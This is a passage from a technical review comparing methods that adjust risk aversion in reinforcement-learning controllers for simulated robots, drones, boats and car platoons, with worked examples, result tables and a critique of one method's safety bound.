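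In the main experiments, foot friction and body mass changed by up to 20% from one training episode to the next. On the four-legged robot, ARA's final return was at least 14% higher than that of a risk-neutral policy or any of three fixed risk levels. On the one-legged robot, it only matched the best fixed level. On a two-legged robot that walked over obstacles, ARA ended with a quarter as many failures as the risk-neutral policy and a seventh as many as the fixed risk levels, although two of the fixed levels earned more reward.

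All these tests were in simulation, and ARA changed the risk level during training. When friction and mass stayed constant, some runs with the four-legged robot remained cautious, explored too little and learned much less. The cautious robot avoided new states, so those states stayed unfamiliar.

The error u measures only how unfamiliar a state is. A car cruising at a normal speed and distance is in a familiar state even if its brakes are weaker than any in training. ARA would become more cautious only after the weak brakes had brought the car into an unusual state, such as a very short gap at high speed.

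### Spread of the predicted returns

*Adaptive Risk-Tendency* (Liu, van Kampen and de Croon, 2022) adjusts the risk level during flight, after training has ended. The robot is a Crazyflie, a very small quadcopter with four lasers that detect obstacles up to four metres away. An implicit quantile network predicts the distribution of future reward. Each training episode uses a different random risk level α, so the network is trained at many levels of caution.

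The signal is the spread of the lower half of the predicted returns around the median:

RTV = average of (quantile − median)² over the quantiles up to the median

Right truncated variance (RTV) is the mean squared difference between the lower quantiles and the median. If the median is 10 and the lower quantiles are 8, 8, 8 and 10, RTV is (4 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 3. If the lower quantiles are all 10, RTV is zero.

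The mapping, ART-IQN, borrows a method from bandit problems, in which a program learns which of several options pays best. It keeps one weight for boldness, w₁, and one for caution, w₂. With f as the change in RTV since the last step, it computes

w₁ ← w₁ − 0.5f and w₂ ← w₂ + 0.5f

α = 0.1 + 0.9 · e^(w₁)/(e^(w₁) + e^(w₂))

If w₁ starts 3 above w₂, α starts at 0.96. When RTV has risen by 3, the weights are equal and α is 0.55. When RTV has risen by 6, α is 0.14. Because f is a change in RTV, successive updates add up to the difference between the present RTV and the first one. For a given starting point, α therefore depends only on the present RTV, not on the values in between during the flight.

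Liu and colleagues tested it in 100 random simulated environments for each number of obstacles.

| Risk level | 6 obstacles: success | Collisions | Time | 12 obstacles: success | Collisions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 74% | 15% | 12.5 s | 59% | 17% | 18.5 s |
| α = 0.5 | 73% | 19% | 8.5 s | 66% | 28% | 9.5 s |
| α = 1 | 67% | 30% | 7.9 s | 57% | 41% | 8.1 s |
| ART-IQN | 77% | 17% | 8.3 s | 70% | 15% | 11.8 s |

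With 12 obstacles, ART-IQN collided about as rarely as the most cautious fixed setting and took much less time. Over 100 runs, differences of two or three percentage points could be due to chance, but the difference from the risk-neutral policy's 41% is too large for that.

Liu and colleagues also flew a real Crazyflie drone and report that ART-IQN again balanced speed and safety better than risk-neutral and cautious policies. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position. Zango and Lan (2026), in *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale*, a review of drones under 50 grams, consider such systems unworkable outside the laboratory. They add that gusts and motor vibration easily disturb these drones and that standard simulators often miss these effects. Liu and colleagues' simulator treats the drone as a point that executes every command instantly, so the predicted spread cannot include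 risks from gusts or slow motors.

RTV measures chance, including the chance that an obstacle lies between the laser beams, but not how much the drone has yet to learn about its environment. Liu and colleagues explain that the drone in an example flight started at α = 1 because it did not know the environment yet. A rule that responded to this lack of knowledge would have made the drone start cautiously.

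Shi, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*, use a similar signal with a simpler mapping. They train a risk-neutral walking policy and a cautious one with α = 0.5. A controller uses the cautious policy when the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of the predicted returns is wide, and the risk-neutral policy otherwise. Extreme predictions affect this gap less than they would affect a variance.

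To teach the critic about risk, the simulator sometimes subtracts a large penalty when the robot tilts too far or strains a joint. The penalty has a probability of only one in 10,000 per step, so it hardly changes the average return but adds a small chance of a very low one. That chance may be too small for the switch to detect. Over 100 steps, roughly the planning horizon in this training, a robot that exceeded one threshold at every step would have about a 1% chance of a penalty, while 25% of returns fall below the lower quartile. The quartile difference probably reflects terrain and pushes instead.

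On a simulated track with easy and difficult terrain, the difference widened when the robot stepped off a platform or crossed obstacles. In 500 runs, switching gave higher returns than the single policies at the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile. The cautious policy ran on a real Unitree Aliengo, where it recovered from pushes and missed steps, but switching was tested only in simulation.

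The cautious policy accounts for much of the method's safety, even without switching. In simulation, it landed safely from a 40-centimetre platform in 93% of attempts, compared with 44% for Rapid Motor Adaptation and 21% for a policy with wider domain randomisation. From 45 centimetres, it succeeded in only 31% of attempts, compared with 21% for Rapid Motor Adaptation.

### Distance to the nearest obstacle

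A robot can also adjust its caution without estimating uncertainty at all. Lin, McConnell and Englot (2023), in *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simulated boat that has to avoid obstacles in currents it cannot see. Within the ten-metre range of its laser scanner, the risk level is

α = distance to the nearest obstacle / 10 metres

and beyond that range α is 1. An obstacle four metres away gives α = 0.4. The network trains with α = 1 throughout, and the rule applies only afterwards.

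The table shows results from 500 random environments in the harder of two settings, which has eight vortices and ten obstacles. The last column gives the remaining failures, which are collisions and runs that took too long.

| Risk level | Success | Left the test area | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25 | 60% | 29% | 11% |
| α = 0.5 | 76% | 9% | 15% |
| α = 0.75 | 78% | 7% | 15% |
| α = 1 | 76% | 3% | 21% |
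| Distance rule | 81% | 4% | 15% |

The most cautious boat often left the area. The distance rule avoided this because it is risk-neutral in open water, but its other failures were at least as common as at α = 0.5 or 0.75. In the easier setting, the rule succeeded in 95% of runs, compared with 94% for three of the fixed levels. Lin and colleagues leave tests on a real boat to future work.

Distance measures only how close the danger is. A boat four metres from a rock gets α = 0.4 whether the water is still or a current is pushing the boat onto the rock. For a car, the rule would allow the least cautious setting on an icy road as long as the road ahead was empty.

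### Disagreement between networks

In *DRL-ORA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) try to separate uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to chance. They train several networks with different starting weights, each of which predicts a return distribution. Taking the mean of each distribution removes the chance within it, so the remaining disagreement between the networks represents ignorance.

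The mapping is less direct than in the other rules. Let X be the set of estimates for one action, here treated as costs, and let ρ_α(X) be the average of the worst share α of them. After each update from X to X′, the program computes for every candidate α

loss(α) = |ρ_α(X) − ρ_α(X′)|

and picks the α with the smallest total loss so far, after a small random adjustment in favour of higher values. For example, an update might change the estimates of five networks in one of two ways:

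| Before | After | Loss at α = 1 (average) | Loss at α = 0.2 (worst estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 13 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 13 | 8, 9, 10, 10, 13 | 3 | 0 |

The networks move closer together in both updates, but the first update favours a risk-neutral policy and the second a very cautious one. The rule therefore moves towards the risk level at which the estimates are most stable, which may not be the safest. Wu and colleagues prove that the rule's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed α by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of steps. This guarantee applies to the stability of the estimates and does not limit collisions.

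The method was tested in Liu and colleagues' drone simulator, with 500 runs per setting. Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (TOP) is an earlier method that chooses a risk level once per episode, based on which levels have raised the reward.

| Method | 6 obstacles: success | Collisions | 12 obstacles: success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 74% | 10% | 52% | 25% |
| ART-IQN | 73% | 15% | 54% | 25% |
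| TOP | 78% | 5% | 60% | 26% |
| DRL-ORA | 81% | 13% | 64% | 28% |

DRL-ORA reached the goal most often, mainly because it timed out less, but it did not have the fewest collisions in either setting. With 12 obstacles, ART-IQN collided as often as the risk-neutral policy, although it had cut collisions from 41% to 15% in Liu and colleagues' test. Wu and colleagues suggest that ART-IQN struggles among many obstacles because it relies on the current observation and has no memory.

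DRL-ORA adapts its risk level during training and was tested only in simulation. On the drone task, it started with a high α and became more cautious later, when the disagreement grew. Taking more risk early is harmless in a simulator, but a real drone would then be taking the most risk when it had learned the least.

### Three situations for the platoon car

Three situations involving the platoon car help compare what the signals respond to. In the first, the car's brakes are weaker than any in training, but it is cruising in ordinary traffic. In the second, the brakes are like those in training, but the driver ahead is erratic. In the third, the brakes are again like those in training, and the car is moving towards a wall at walking pace. The table shows how much caution each signal should produce after thorough training.

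| Signal | Unfamiliar brakes | Erratic driver | Nearby wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the state | Low | Low | Low |
| Disagreement between networks | Low | Low | Low |
| Spread of predicted returns | No higher than with familiar brakes | High | Low |
| Distance | Depends only on the gap | Depends only on the gap | High |

None of the signals detects the unfamiliar brakes while the car is cruising. Novelty and disagreement measure ignorance only about states and actions that training rarely covered. They could detect unfamiliar brakes earlier if their networks also took recent transitions as input.

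The spread of returns covers part of the problem. If brakes varied in training and the critic cannot observe them, its predicted distribution includes the outcomes with weak brakes. But this spread stays the same after a hundred hard stops, even though the car's record now shows how strong its brakes are. Prasad also found, in an audit of Atari critics, that a learned spread often does not match real differences in risk. Han and Feng instead use the error in the inferred context, which is meant to detect unfamiliar brakes.

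### One objective for ignorance and chance

Even without a separate rule for adjusting α, a policy can become less cautious as it learns about its environment. In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) start with a belief over possible environments and update it after every transition. They maximise the CVaR of the total return, which is uncertain both because the environment is unknown and because outcomes within it are random.

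Suppose a car has weak brakes with probability 0.2. On any drive, the car ahead stops suddenly with probability 0.1, and a car with weak brakes then crashes, for a loss of 30. A method that first averages over traffic gives weak brakes an expected loss of 3, so the average loss over the worst tenth of possible environments (α = 0.1) is also 3. When uncertainty about brakes and traffic is combined, 2% of drives end in a crash, and the average loss over the worst tenth of drives is 0.02 × 30/0.1 = 6. If several normal stops reduce the probability of weak brakes to 0.02, this average falls to 0.6, and the car can drive faster with the same α.

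Rigter and colleagues prove that this CVaR equals the expected result against an adversary that can make any combination of environment and events up to 1/α times as likely. The adversary can split this factor between the environment and the events. With α = 0.1, the factor is 10, so the adversary might double the probability of weak brakes to 0.4 and raise that of a sudden stop fivefold to 0.5. The expected cost is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 30 = 6, as before.

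The same construction shows how the risk level should change within a run. If the adversary made an event five times as likely and the event happens, the adversary has used that part of its budget, and α for the rest of the run rises fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5. The policy therefore becomes less cautious after bad luck, as in the earlier example of the drive with a bad first half.

Finding such a policy requires a lot of computation because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and at each step the adversary can choose from a continuous range of changes to the probabilities. Rigter and colleagues explore the most promising histories with Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs also use, and they use a second optimiser to propose the adversary's moves. The program runs 100,000 simulations before the first decision and 25,000 before each later one.

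They tested it on two small simulated problems. In one, an automated car with a planning horizon of ten decisions chose a route through four types of road with unknown travel times.

| Objective | Average return | Average of the worst fifth | Computing time per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 50.2 | 21.5 | 74 s |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 38.3 | 27.8 | 205 s |

The worst fifth of trips improved by almost a third, but the average return fell by about a quarter. Each decision took about 20 seconds if every trip used all ten decisions, and longer if some used fewer. Even 20 seconds is 400 times as long as the platoon car's control step. In the other problem, a six-round betting game, computing the solution on a grid took 8,620 seconds, while the tree search came close to the same result in 79 seconds or less.

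If a policy were trained in advance, the tree search would not have to run during the drive. Rigter and colleagues tried this for the route problem with a simple policy, which took about ten hours to train. The policy did slightly better than the tree search at α = 0.03 but clearly worse at α = 0.2. The tree search also has to compute the exact belief after every simulated step, so it is restricted to simple beliefs and could not directly use the approximate belief of a neural context encoder.

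### Planning against the worst of many preferences

*Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing α by treating a risk preference as a set of weights on the predicted quantiles. Equal weights give the average, and CVaR puts all the weight on the worst quantiles. The method, PAIQN, draws random weights for individual decisions during training, so the robot tries actions that policies with different levels of caution would prefer. The weights become more equal over time. By step 500,000 in the boat task, the random part of the weights is only about 1%.

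After training, PAIQN scores each action by its worst weighted average,

minimum over w of Σ wₖZₖ

where Zₖ are 64 quantiles of the return and the weights w must stay within a distance ρ of equal weights. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The worst weights are proportional to e^(−λZₖ), and a short search finds the λ that uses up the allowed distance. The calculation adds about 12 milliseconds per decision.

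For small ρ, the score is approximately

average − √(2ρ) × standard deviation

PAIQN therefore subtracts only a tenth of a standard deviation for the boat, where ρ is 0.005. For the ten costs in the previous section, which average 7, it would give a cost of about 7.7, while CVaR over the worst half gives 11.2. For the drone, ρ is 0.0001 and the correction is about a seventieth of a standard deviation. The "worst" preference in these tests is thus close to risk-neutral.

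Zhang and colleagues compared it with the distance and spread rules in the simulators of Lin and Liu. The table gives success rates for an ordinary implicit quantile network (IQN) and for one trained as in PAIQN, in the hardest boat setting (150 environments) and the drone task (300 environments).

| Rule after training | Boat: IQN | Boat: PAIQN | Drone: IQN | Drone: PAIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
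| Best fixed α | 73.3% | 82.7% | 70.2% | 84.0% |
| Distance | 74.0% | 80.0% | 63.3% | 75.7% |
| Spread (RTV) | 65.3% | 72.0% | 68.7% | 84.0% |
| Worst preference | not tested | 86.7% | not tested | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from training. On the boat task, PAIQN's training raised the success rate at the best fixed level by 9.4 percentage points, and planning for the worst preference added another four points (six of the 150 runs). On the drone task, the benefit of this planning was negligible. The collision rate on the boat task fell from 18.0% for the risk-neutral PAIQN policy to 13.3%. On the drone task, PAIQN's collision rate of 7.0% was no better than the 6.2% of an ordinary network at its best fixed level, so its higher success rate came from fewer unfinished runs.

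In the same comparison, neither of the older rules, distance or spread, clearly beat the best fixed α in any column. The spread rule was at a disadvantage with the boat policies, which had trained without varied risk levels, but the ordinary drone policy had trained with them. The fixed α also had an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues picked the best one after seeing the results.

PAIQN has not been run on hardware. Its ρ comes from separate validation environments and then stays fixed, so the policy becomes more cautious only when the predicted returns become more spread out. Like the spread rule, it responds to the randomness its critic learned in the simulator.

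## Setting the risk level from the error in the inferred context

Han and Feng set the risk level η by estimating the likely error in the inferred context z. A car that has just set off has recorded few transitions, so z may be badly wrong, and η is high. As the car records more, the likely error shrinks and η comes down. They decide how far η can come down by converting the error in z into an amount of extra cost and requiring the added caution to reduce the cost by at least that much.

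The risk-neutral policy runs on the new machine with the same weights it had after training. During a drive, the only things that change are the estimate of z, the risk level, and a small correction to each action.

### How an error in z limits the cost

Let z* be the context that the encoder would settle on after an unlimited number of transitions from the real machine, and let ẑ be its estimate after N transitions. The expected context error is

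ε(N) = E‖ẑ − z*‖

which is the average distance between the two. If ẑ is off by 0.3 in one component and by 0.4 in another, the distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

The bound rests on three assumptions. With the correct context, the policy meets the cost limit d. The real machine lies within the range of the training environments. And the expected cost changes by at most L for each unit of distance in z, so L measures how sensitive the cost is to a wrong context. Han and Feng conclude that

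J_c ≤ d + L · ε(N)

With a limit of 20, a sensitivity of 4 and an expected error of 0.5, the expected cost on the real machine is at most 22.

Caution has to remove the excess of 2. Let Δ(η) be the saving at risk level η, which is the expected cost of the risk-neutral policy minus that of the cautious one. The bound for the cautious policy is d + L · ε(N) − Δ(η), and this is no higher than d if

Δ(η) ≥ L · ε(N)

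The car can then use the lowest η that meets this condition, since more caution usually loses reward.

The condition ignores how far the policy's cost is below the limit. If the cost with the correct context is 18 and the limit is 20, caution can reduce the cost by 2 less than the formula requires. But the first assumption requires the policy to meet the limit in every training environment, and training with a Lagrange multiplier controls only the average. In the earlier example, where the policy's cost was 6 in nine environments and 40 in the tenth, the bound for the tenth would have to start from 40.

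### A schedule with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose L is 4 and the limit is 20. The expected error is 1 after one transition, 0.5 after four and 0.25 after sixteen. Caution saves 1 at η = 0.5, 2.2 at η = 0.75 and 3 at η = 0.9.

| Transitions | Driving time | Expected error | Saving needed | Lowest sufficient η | Bound on the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 1 | 4 | None | 21 at η = 0.9 |
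| 4 | 0.2 s | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 0.8 s | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 20 |

After one transition, even the most cautious setting is not enough. After four, η = 0.75 is enough, and after sixteen the car can use η = 0.5.

The schedule depends heavily on the sensitivity L. If the true value is 6 instead of 4, the savings needed are 6, 3 and 1.5. A car that follows the table would have a bound of 20.8 after four transitions and 20.5 after sixteen, both above the limit.

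In this example, the error halves each time the number of transitions quadruples. If that continued, the saving needed would be 0.5 after 64 transitions and 0.25 after 256, but it would never reach 0. In Han and Feng's navigation task, the saving from caution almost vanished at about η = 0.25, so η levelled off there instead of falling to 0.

### Estimating the three quantities in simulation

Nobody can measure ε, L or Δ on the real machine before it has driven, so Han and Feng estimate them in simulated environments drawn from the training distribution.

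A simulator stores masses and frictions, but not z*, the correct value of the context z. As a substitute for z*, the method uses the context that the encoder infers from a very long record of each simulated car. It then runs the encoder on only N transitions from the same car and measures the distance between the two contexts. The sensitivity is the difference in the policy's cost under the two contexts, divided by that distance. The saving is the difference in cost between risk-neutral and cautious driving.

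For one simulated car, the long record might give 0.8 for one component of z, while four transitions give 0.3. If the other components are equal, the error is 0.5. If the policy's cost is 17 with the first context and 19 with the second, the sensitivity is 2/0.5 = 4. If driving at η = 0.75 lowers the cost from 19 to 16.8, the saving is 2.2.

The error, sensitivity and saving differ between simulated cars. Han and Feng propose using a high quantile for the error and sensitivity and a low quantile for the saving, so that most cars are better than the calibration assumes. This gives a schedule of η for each N.

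The rule therefore depends on the number of transitions the car has recorded, not on their contents, so a car with familiar brakes and one with unusual brakes follow the same schedule. The variance of the encoder's belief does not affect η either, and η keeps falling even if the road turns icy. Han and Feng consider only environments that stay fixed, and suggest adding a detector for sudden changes such as ice.

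The calibration can also underestimate the error for a given N if the N transitions come from random moments of a long simulated drive. Sixteen such transitions will probably include some braking, acceleration and cruising, but the first sixteen transitions of a real drive cover 0.8 seconds and may be nearly identical. Taking the first N transitions of each simulated drive would give a more realistic estimate.

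The sensitivity L is hard to estimate because the measured cost is noisy. If the cost measured from a limited number of runs is off by 0.5, the estimate of L shifts by 0.5 when the context error is 1, but by 10 when the context error is 0.05. The estimate therefore becomes less reliable as N grows and the context error shrinks.

The saving should be calculated from runs in which the policy receives the inaccurate context. Han and Feng describe using the context from the long record, but their formula uses ẑ, the estimate from N transitions. Only the formula matches deployment, where the cost critic also receives ẑ. If ẑ wrongly indicates strong brakes, the predicted tail cost may stay within the limit, in which case the car makes no correction and saves nothing.

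### Turning a risk level into an action

At every step, the risk-neutral policy proposes an action a₀. The program checks its upper-tail cost, Q_c^η, which is the average of the predicted costs above the η-quantile. If this is at most d, the car carries out a₀ unchanged. Otherwise the program looks for a similar action with a lower tail cost. It tries to solve

maximise Q_r(s, a, ẑ) − β‖a − a₀‖² subject to Q_c^η(s, a, ẑ) ≤ d

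where Q_r is the expected future reward and the weight β penalises actions far from a₀.

It does this by repeating two steps, starting at a = a₀:

a′ = a + α_r(∇Q_r − 2β(a − a₀))

a ← a′ − α_c∇Q_c^η

The first step moves the action towards higher reward and back towards a₀. The second moves it towards lower tail cost. The numbers α_r and α_c set the sizes of the steps, and the program keeps the action between full braking and full throttle. It stops as soon as the tail cost is within the limit, or after a fixed number of rounds. If the last action is called a_ref, the car carries out

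a_η = a₀ + η(a_ref − a₀)

At η = 0 this is the original action, and at η = 1 it is the fully corrected one.

For example, suppose (again with invented numbers) that η is 0.5, the policy proposes a light throttle of 0.2, and the critic's tail cost is 20.8 + 8a. The proposed action then has a tail cost of 22.4, above the limit of 20. With a reward gradient of 2 and α_r = 0.01, the first step raises the throttle to 0.22. With a cost gradient of 8 and α_c = 0.05, the second step lowers it by 0.4 to −0.18, which is light braking. The tail cost is now 19.36, below the limit, so the search stops.

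The blend then applies only part of the correction. At η = 0.5, the car carries out 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.18 − 0.2) = 0.01, which has a tail cost of 20.88, again above the limit of 20. The blend would have to apply at least 79% of the correction to meet the limit. The method therefore does not enforce the constraint in its own optimisation problem, even when the critic is perfect and the search succeeds.

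In this procedure, the risk level both selects the tail and scales the correction. At η = 0.25, the tail average is only slightly above the ordinary average, so few actions need a correction, and the car applies only a quarter of each one. This probably explains why the saving was almost zero at that level.

The calculation is fast enough for the platoon, which has a control step of 50 milliseconds. On a desktop computer with a graphics card, five rounds take about 3.5 milliseconds and fifteen take about 9.2.

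Like WCSAC, the method applies the same limit at every step. A car that has already accumulated a cost of 15 can therefore take an action with a predicted further cost of 19 without correction, which would bring the episode's total to about 34.

The search also depends on the slope of the critic's predictions. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) corrects actions in a similar way, but its cost model is convex (bowl-shaped) in the action, so a search that follows the slope downwards cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Han and Feng's critic need not be convex. If a robot is heading straight for an obstacle and could pass it equally well on either side, the predicted cost may be highest in the middle, where its slope would be zero and the cost step would not turn the robot either way.

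Critics are also less reliable for actions that were rare in training. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot handling a bag, where the safety critic learned mostly from the actions of a policy that avoided failure. The training data contained few actions such as dragging the bag along the table, which the critic had to evaluate during use. Han and Feng's penalty for moving away from a₀ reduces this problem, but it also limits how much the correction can lower the cost when a₀ is very unsafe.

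### The two meanings of z in the proof

The cost of a deployed policy depends on both the context that describes the machine and the context that the policy receives. Han and Feng write the expected cost as J_c(π | z), using a single z for both, which leaves out the most important case, where the two differ.

Suppose z = 1 stands for strong brakes and z = −1 for weak ones, and the policy has these expected costs:

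| Machine | Policy receives z = 1 | Policy receives z = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong brakes | 18 | 17 |
| Weak brakes | 40 | 18 |

With the correct context, the cost is 18 on both cars. If J_c(π | z) means the cost on car z with the correct input, it is the same for both, so a sensitivity of L = 0 satisfies the assumption. With a limit of 18, the upper bound on the cost for a car with weak brakes would then be 18 for any estimate of z, but the real cost is 40 if the encoder infers strong brakes.

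Han and Feng explain their assumption as saying that the cost changes smoothly when the environment's context changes. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization*, prove a result of this kind with a notation that keeps the environment and the policy apart. If the transition probabilities and rewards change gradually with the environment, the performance of a fixed policy changes by at most

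L_r/(1 − γ) + γL_pR/(1 − γ)²

per unit of change. L_r and L_p are the rates at which rewards and transition probabilities change, and R is the largest possible reward. The same formula works for costs. With L_r = 0, L_p = 0.01 and a largest cost of 0.2, it gives 0.76 for γ = 0.95 and 19.8 for γ = 0.99.

This result compares two machines under the same policy. A deployed car is a single machine whose policy may receive the wrong context, so the proof needs a different assumption. Write C(z*, u) for the expected cost on the real machine when the policy receives the context u. The repaired assumption is

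|C(z*, u) − C(z*, z*)| ≤ L‖u − z*‖

for every u that the encoder might produce. The rest takes one line. Because C(z*, z*) is at most d, C(z*, ẑ) is at most d + L‖ẑ − z*‖, and averaging over ẑ gives Han and Feng's bound. In the table, L now has to be at least (40 − 18)/2 = 11.

The bound keeps its form, but L has a new meaning. The calibration can measure the right quantity, provided both runs use the same simulated car and differ only in the context that the policy receives.

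### When the repaired assumption holds

A wrong context does harm only by changing the policy's actions, so a policy with the wrong context can count as an imperfect copy of the same policy with the correct one. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) bounds the extra cost when a learner copies an expert imperfectly. If the future cost changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of change in the action, the learner's extra cost is at most that amount times the total error in its actions.

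Suppose that a change of 1 in the context changes the platoon car's action by at most 0.1, and that a change of 1 in the action raises the future cost by at most 2. A context error of 1 then adds at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 at each step. With γ = 0.95, the discounted sum over all steps is at most 0.2/(1 − 0.95) = 4, which is the value of L in the invented schedule.

The same calculation covers a car that updates its context while it drives, whereas Han and Feng's theorem keeps N fixed for the whole episode. If the error starts at 1 and falls with the square root of the number of transitions, the discounted sum is about 1.3 instead of 4. Using the theorem to set the risk level therefore makes a car that keeps updating more cautious at the start than necessary. However, the theorem also doesn't cover a risk level that changes during the episode.

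The future cost can change abruptly with the action. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two systems, each with its own controller. Both systems are stable without control, and each controller keeps its own system stable but destabilizes the other. A context-based policy is in effect a collection of controllers, one for each z. Even if it performs well with the correct z in every training environment, it may still be unsafe when it uses the controller for strong brakes in a car with weak brakes.

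*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) shows that the cost changes in proportion to a small change in the policy as long as discounting shrinks later costs faster than small differences grow along a run. These differences may grow by up to about 5% per step with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, but only about 1% with γ = 0.99.

Beyond this threshold, a fixed L may not exist. If the difference grows by about 11% per step and γ is 0.95, Wang and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that the change in cost is at most a constant times the square root of the context error. An error of 0.01 could then add up to 0.1 times that constant. Halving this bound requires reducing the error to a quarter of its size. If the error is proportional to 1/√N, that takes sixteen times as many transitions, compared with four times as many under the repaired assumption.

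In this case, the calibrated L would keep rising as N grows, because the cost difference shrinks more slowly than the context error. Noise in the measured costs has the same effect, so an engineer who sees L rising should first repeat the calibration with more runs.

### Caution before there is enough data

Han and Feng's existence theorem guarantees that, after some minimum number of transitions N_min, there is always a risk level whose saving exceeds L · ε(N). The proof picks any risk level and treats its saving as a fixed positive number. Because ε(N) approaches zero, L · ε(N) eventually falls below that number.

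This argument works only if the saving from caution is strictly above zero, but the paper argues only that it is not negative. If the saving is zero, the condition holds only when the context error is exactly zero. The saving also depends on ẑ and therefore on N, so it must stay above some fixed positive amount as N grows. In the navigation task, the saving is close to zero at about η = 0.25.

Even the claim that caution never raises the cost is unproven. Han and Feng prove that the upper-tail average rises with η, but this result concerns predictions for a single action and does not establish that correcting a car's actions lowers its cost over a whole drive. In the platoon, for instance, harder braking can increase the risk from the car behind.

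The critic also does not match the corrected policy. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that when an agent starts choosing actions by their tail values, the learned values become wrong, because they are based on later actions following the old policy. In the paper's experiments, an agent that chose actions this way behaved erratically and did worse than one trained directly for CVaR. Han and Feng's critic learned the costs of risk-neutral driving, but on the new machine the program corrects the later actions too. Their corrections stay closer to the original policy, so the mismatch may be smaller than in those experiments.

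The theorem does not apply before N_min, when the policy has the least information about the machine. This gap is short in the invented schedule. If the error falls with the square root of N, η = 0.9 is enough from the second transition. With L = 40 instead of 4, no risk level would be enough until the 178th transition, almost nine seconds into the drive.

The error is largest before the first transition, when the program draws ẑ at random from the prior. If the real contexts are spread like the prior, the average error is then about 3.0, the average distance between two random draws in five dimensions. With L = 4, the saving from caution would have to be 12. Using the prior's mean of zero instead of a random draw would reduce the average error to about 2.1 and the required saving to 8.5, but the most cautious setting saves only 3.

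Han and Feng take the initial η from the calibration, but they give no rule for when no risk level provides enough protection. A car would then need some other protection, such as a longer following distance or a pessimistic policy that does not use a context.

### Medians in place of cautious estimates

The calibration would leave a margin for unusual machines if it used high quantiles for the error and the sensitivity and a low quantile for the saving. Han and Feng instead use medians for all three to simplify the implementation, and say that this loses no generality. But half of the simulated cars then have a larger error than the schedule assumes, half have a higher sensitivity, and half have a smaller saving. The median error can also be well below the expected error in the bound, because a few cars with very large errors raise the average but not the median.

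Combining separate medians can hide most of the extra cost. Three simulated cars might give these invented results:

| Car | Context error | Extra cost | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 3 | 30 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |

The median error is 0.2 and the median sensitivity is 3, so the schedule would require a saving of 0.6. Two of the three cars have an extra cost of 3.

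Using high quantiles would help, but the stated probability of safety would still be too optimistic. Han and Feng take the smallest of the three separate probabilities, so if each estimate is cautious enough for 90% of machines, their formula gives 90%. But each estimate may fail for different machines. In the worst case, a different 10% fail on each estimate, and only 70% of machines satisfy all three. If the failures are independent, the share is 0.9³, or about 73%. With medians, no machine satisfies all three in the worst case, and if the failures are independent, 12.5% do. These shares are not the probability of meeting the cost limit, because a machine can still be safe if one favourable value makes up for an unfavourable one.

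A simpler calibration would avoid multiplying the sensitivity by the context error. For each simulated car, the sensitivity is the extra cost divided by the context error, so the product is just the extra cost. An engineer could instead measure the cautious policy's total cost with N transitions in every simulated car, and choose the lowest η at which enough cars stay within the limit.

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) provides the statistics for such a direct test. The researchers run a finished policy in randomly drawn environments and calculate a lower bound on the share of new environments in which its expected performance is good enough. In the simplest case, an engineer knows the policy's exact expected cost in each of 250 randomly drawn simulated cars, and all 250 meet the limit. If only 98.2%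 of all possible cars met it, the chance of this result would be 0.982²⁵⁰, or about 1%. The engineer can therefore be 99% confident that the true share is at least about 98%.

Real tests estimate each car's expected cost from a limited number of runs, and Schnitzer and colleagues' theorem accounts for this second source of error. In their simulated experiments, the guaranteed shares were close to those measured with ten million runs per environment. The test treats the policy as a whole, so it could cover the encoder, the schedule and the action corrections together, without assuming anything about L. The engineer should choose η on one set of simulated cars and test it on another, because a level chosen because it did well on the first set will tend to look safer there than it is.

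### Machines outside the training range

Both the bound and a direct test in simulation require the real machine to fall within the range of simulated ones. Schnitzer and colleagues leave transfer from simulation to reality for future work. Han and Feng assume that the real environment lies within the training distribution, and that the simulated estimates of ε, L and Δ hold for the real machine with a stated probability. If every simulated motor responds instantly, for example, the calibration does not measure how quickly the encoder recognises a slow one.

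Most of Han and Feng's tests do not meet the theorem's condition. In the platoon, the training and test ranges for brake strength share only one value, so almost no test car meets it. The navigation task has three levels of difference between training and test. If the parameters vary independently and uniformly, all of them lie within the training ranges in about 47% of test environments at the mild level, 43% at the medium level and less than 1% at the high level. A low cost in these tests would be evidence that the method works beyond the conditions of its proof, but it would not confirm the bound.

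## Test results for context-based risk adjustment

Han and Feng tested their method only in simulation, on a navigation task and on the car platoon. The policies were trained in 2,048 environments, then run with ten random seeds in each of 64 new ones. The method kept the average cost below the limit on both tasks. On the navigation task it was the only one of five methods to do so, but most of the reduction in cost came before the risk level had any effect.

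### The navigation task

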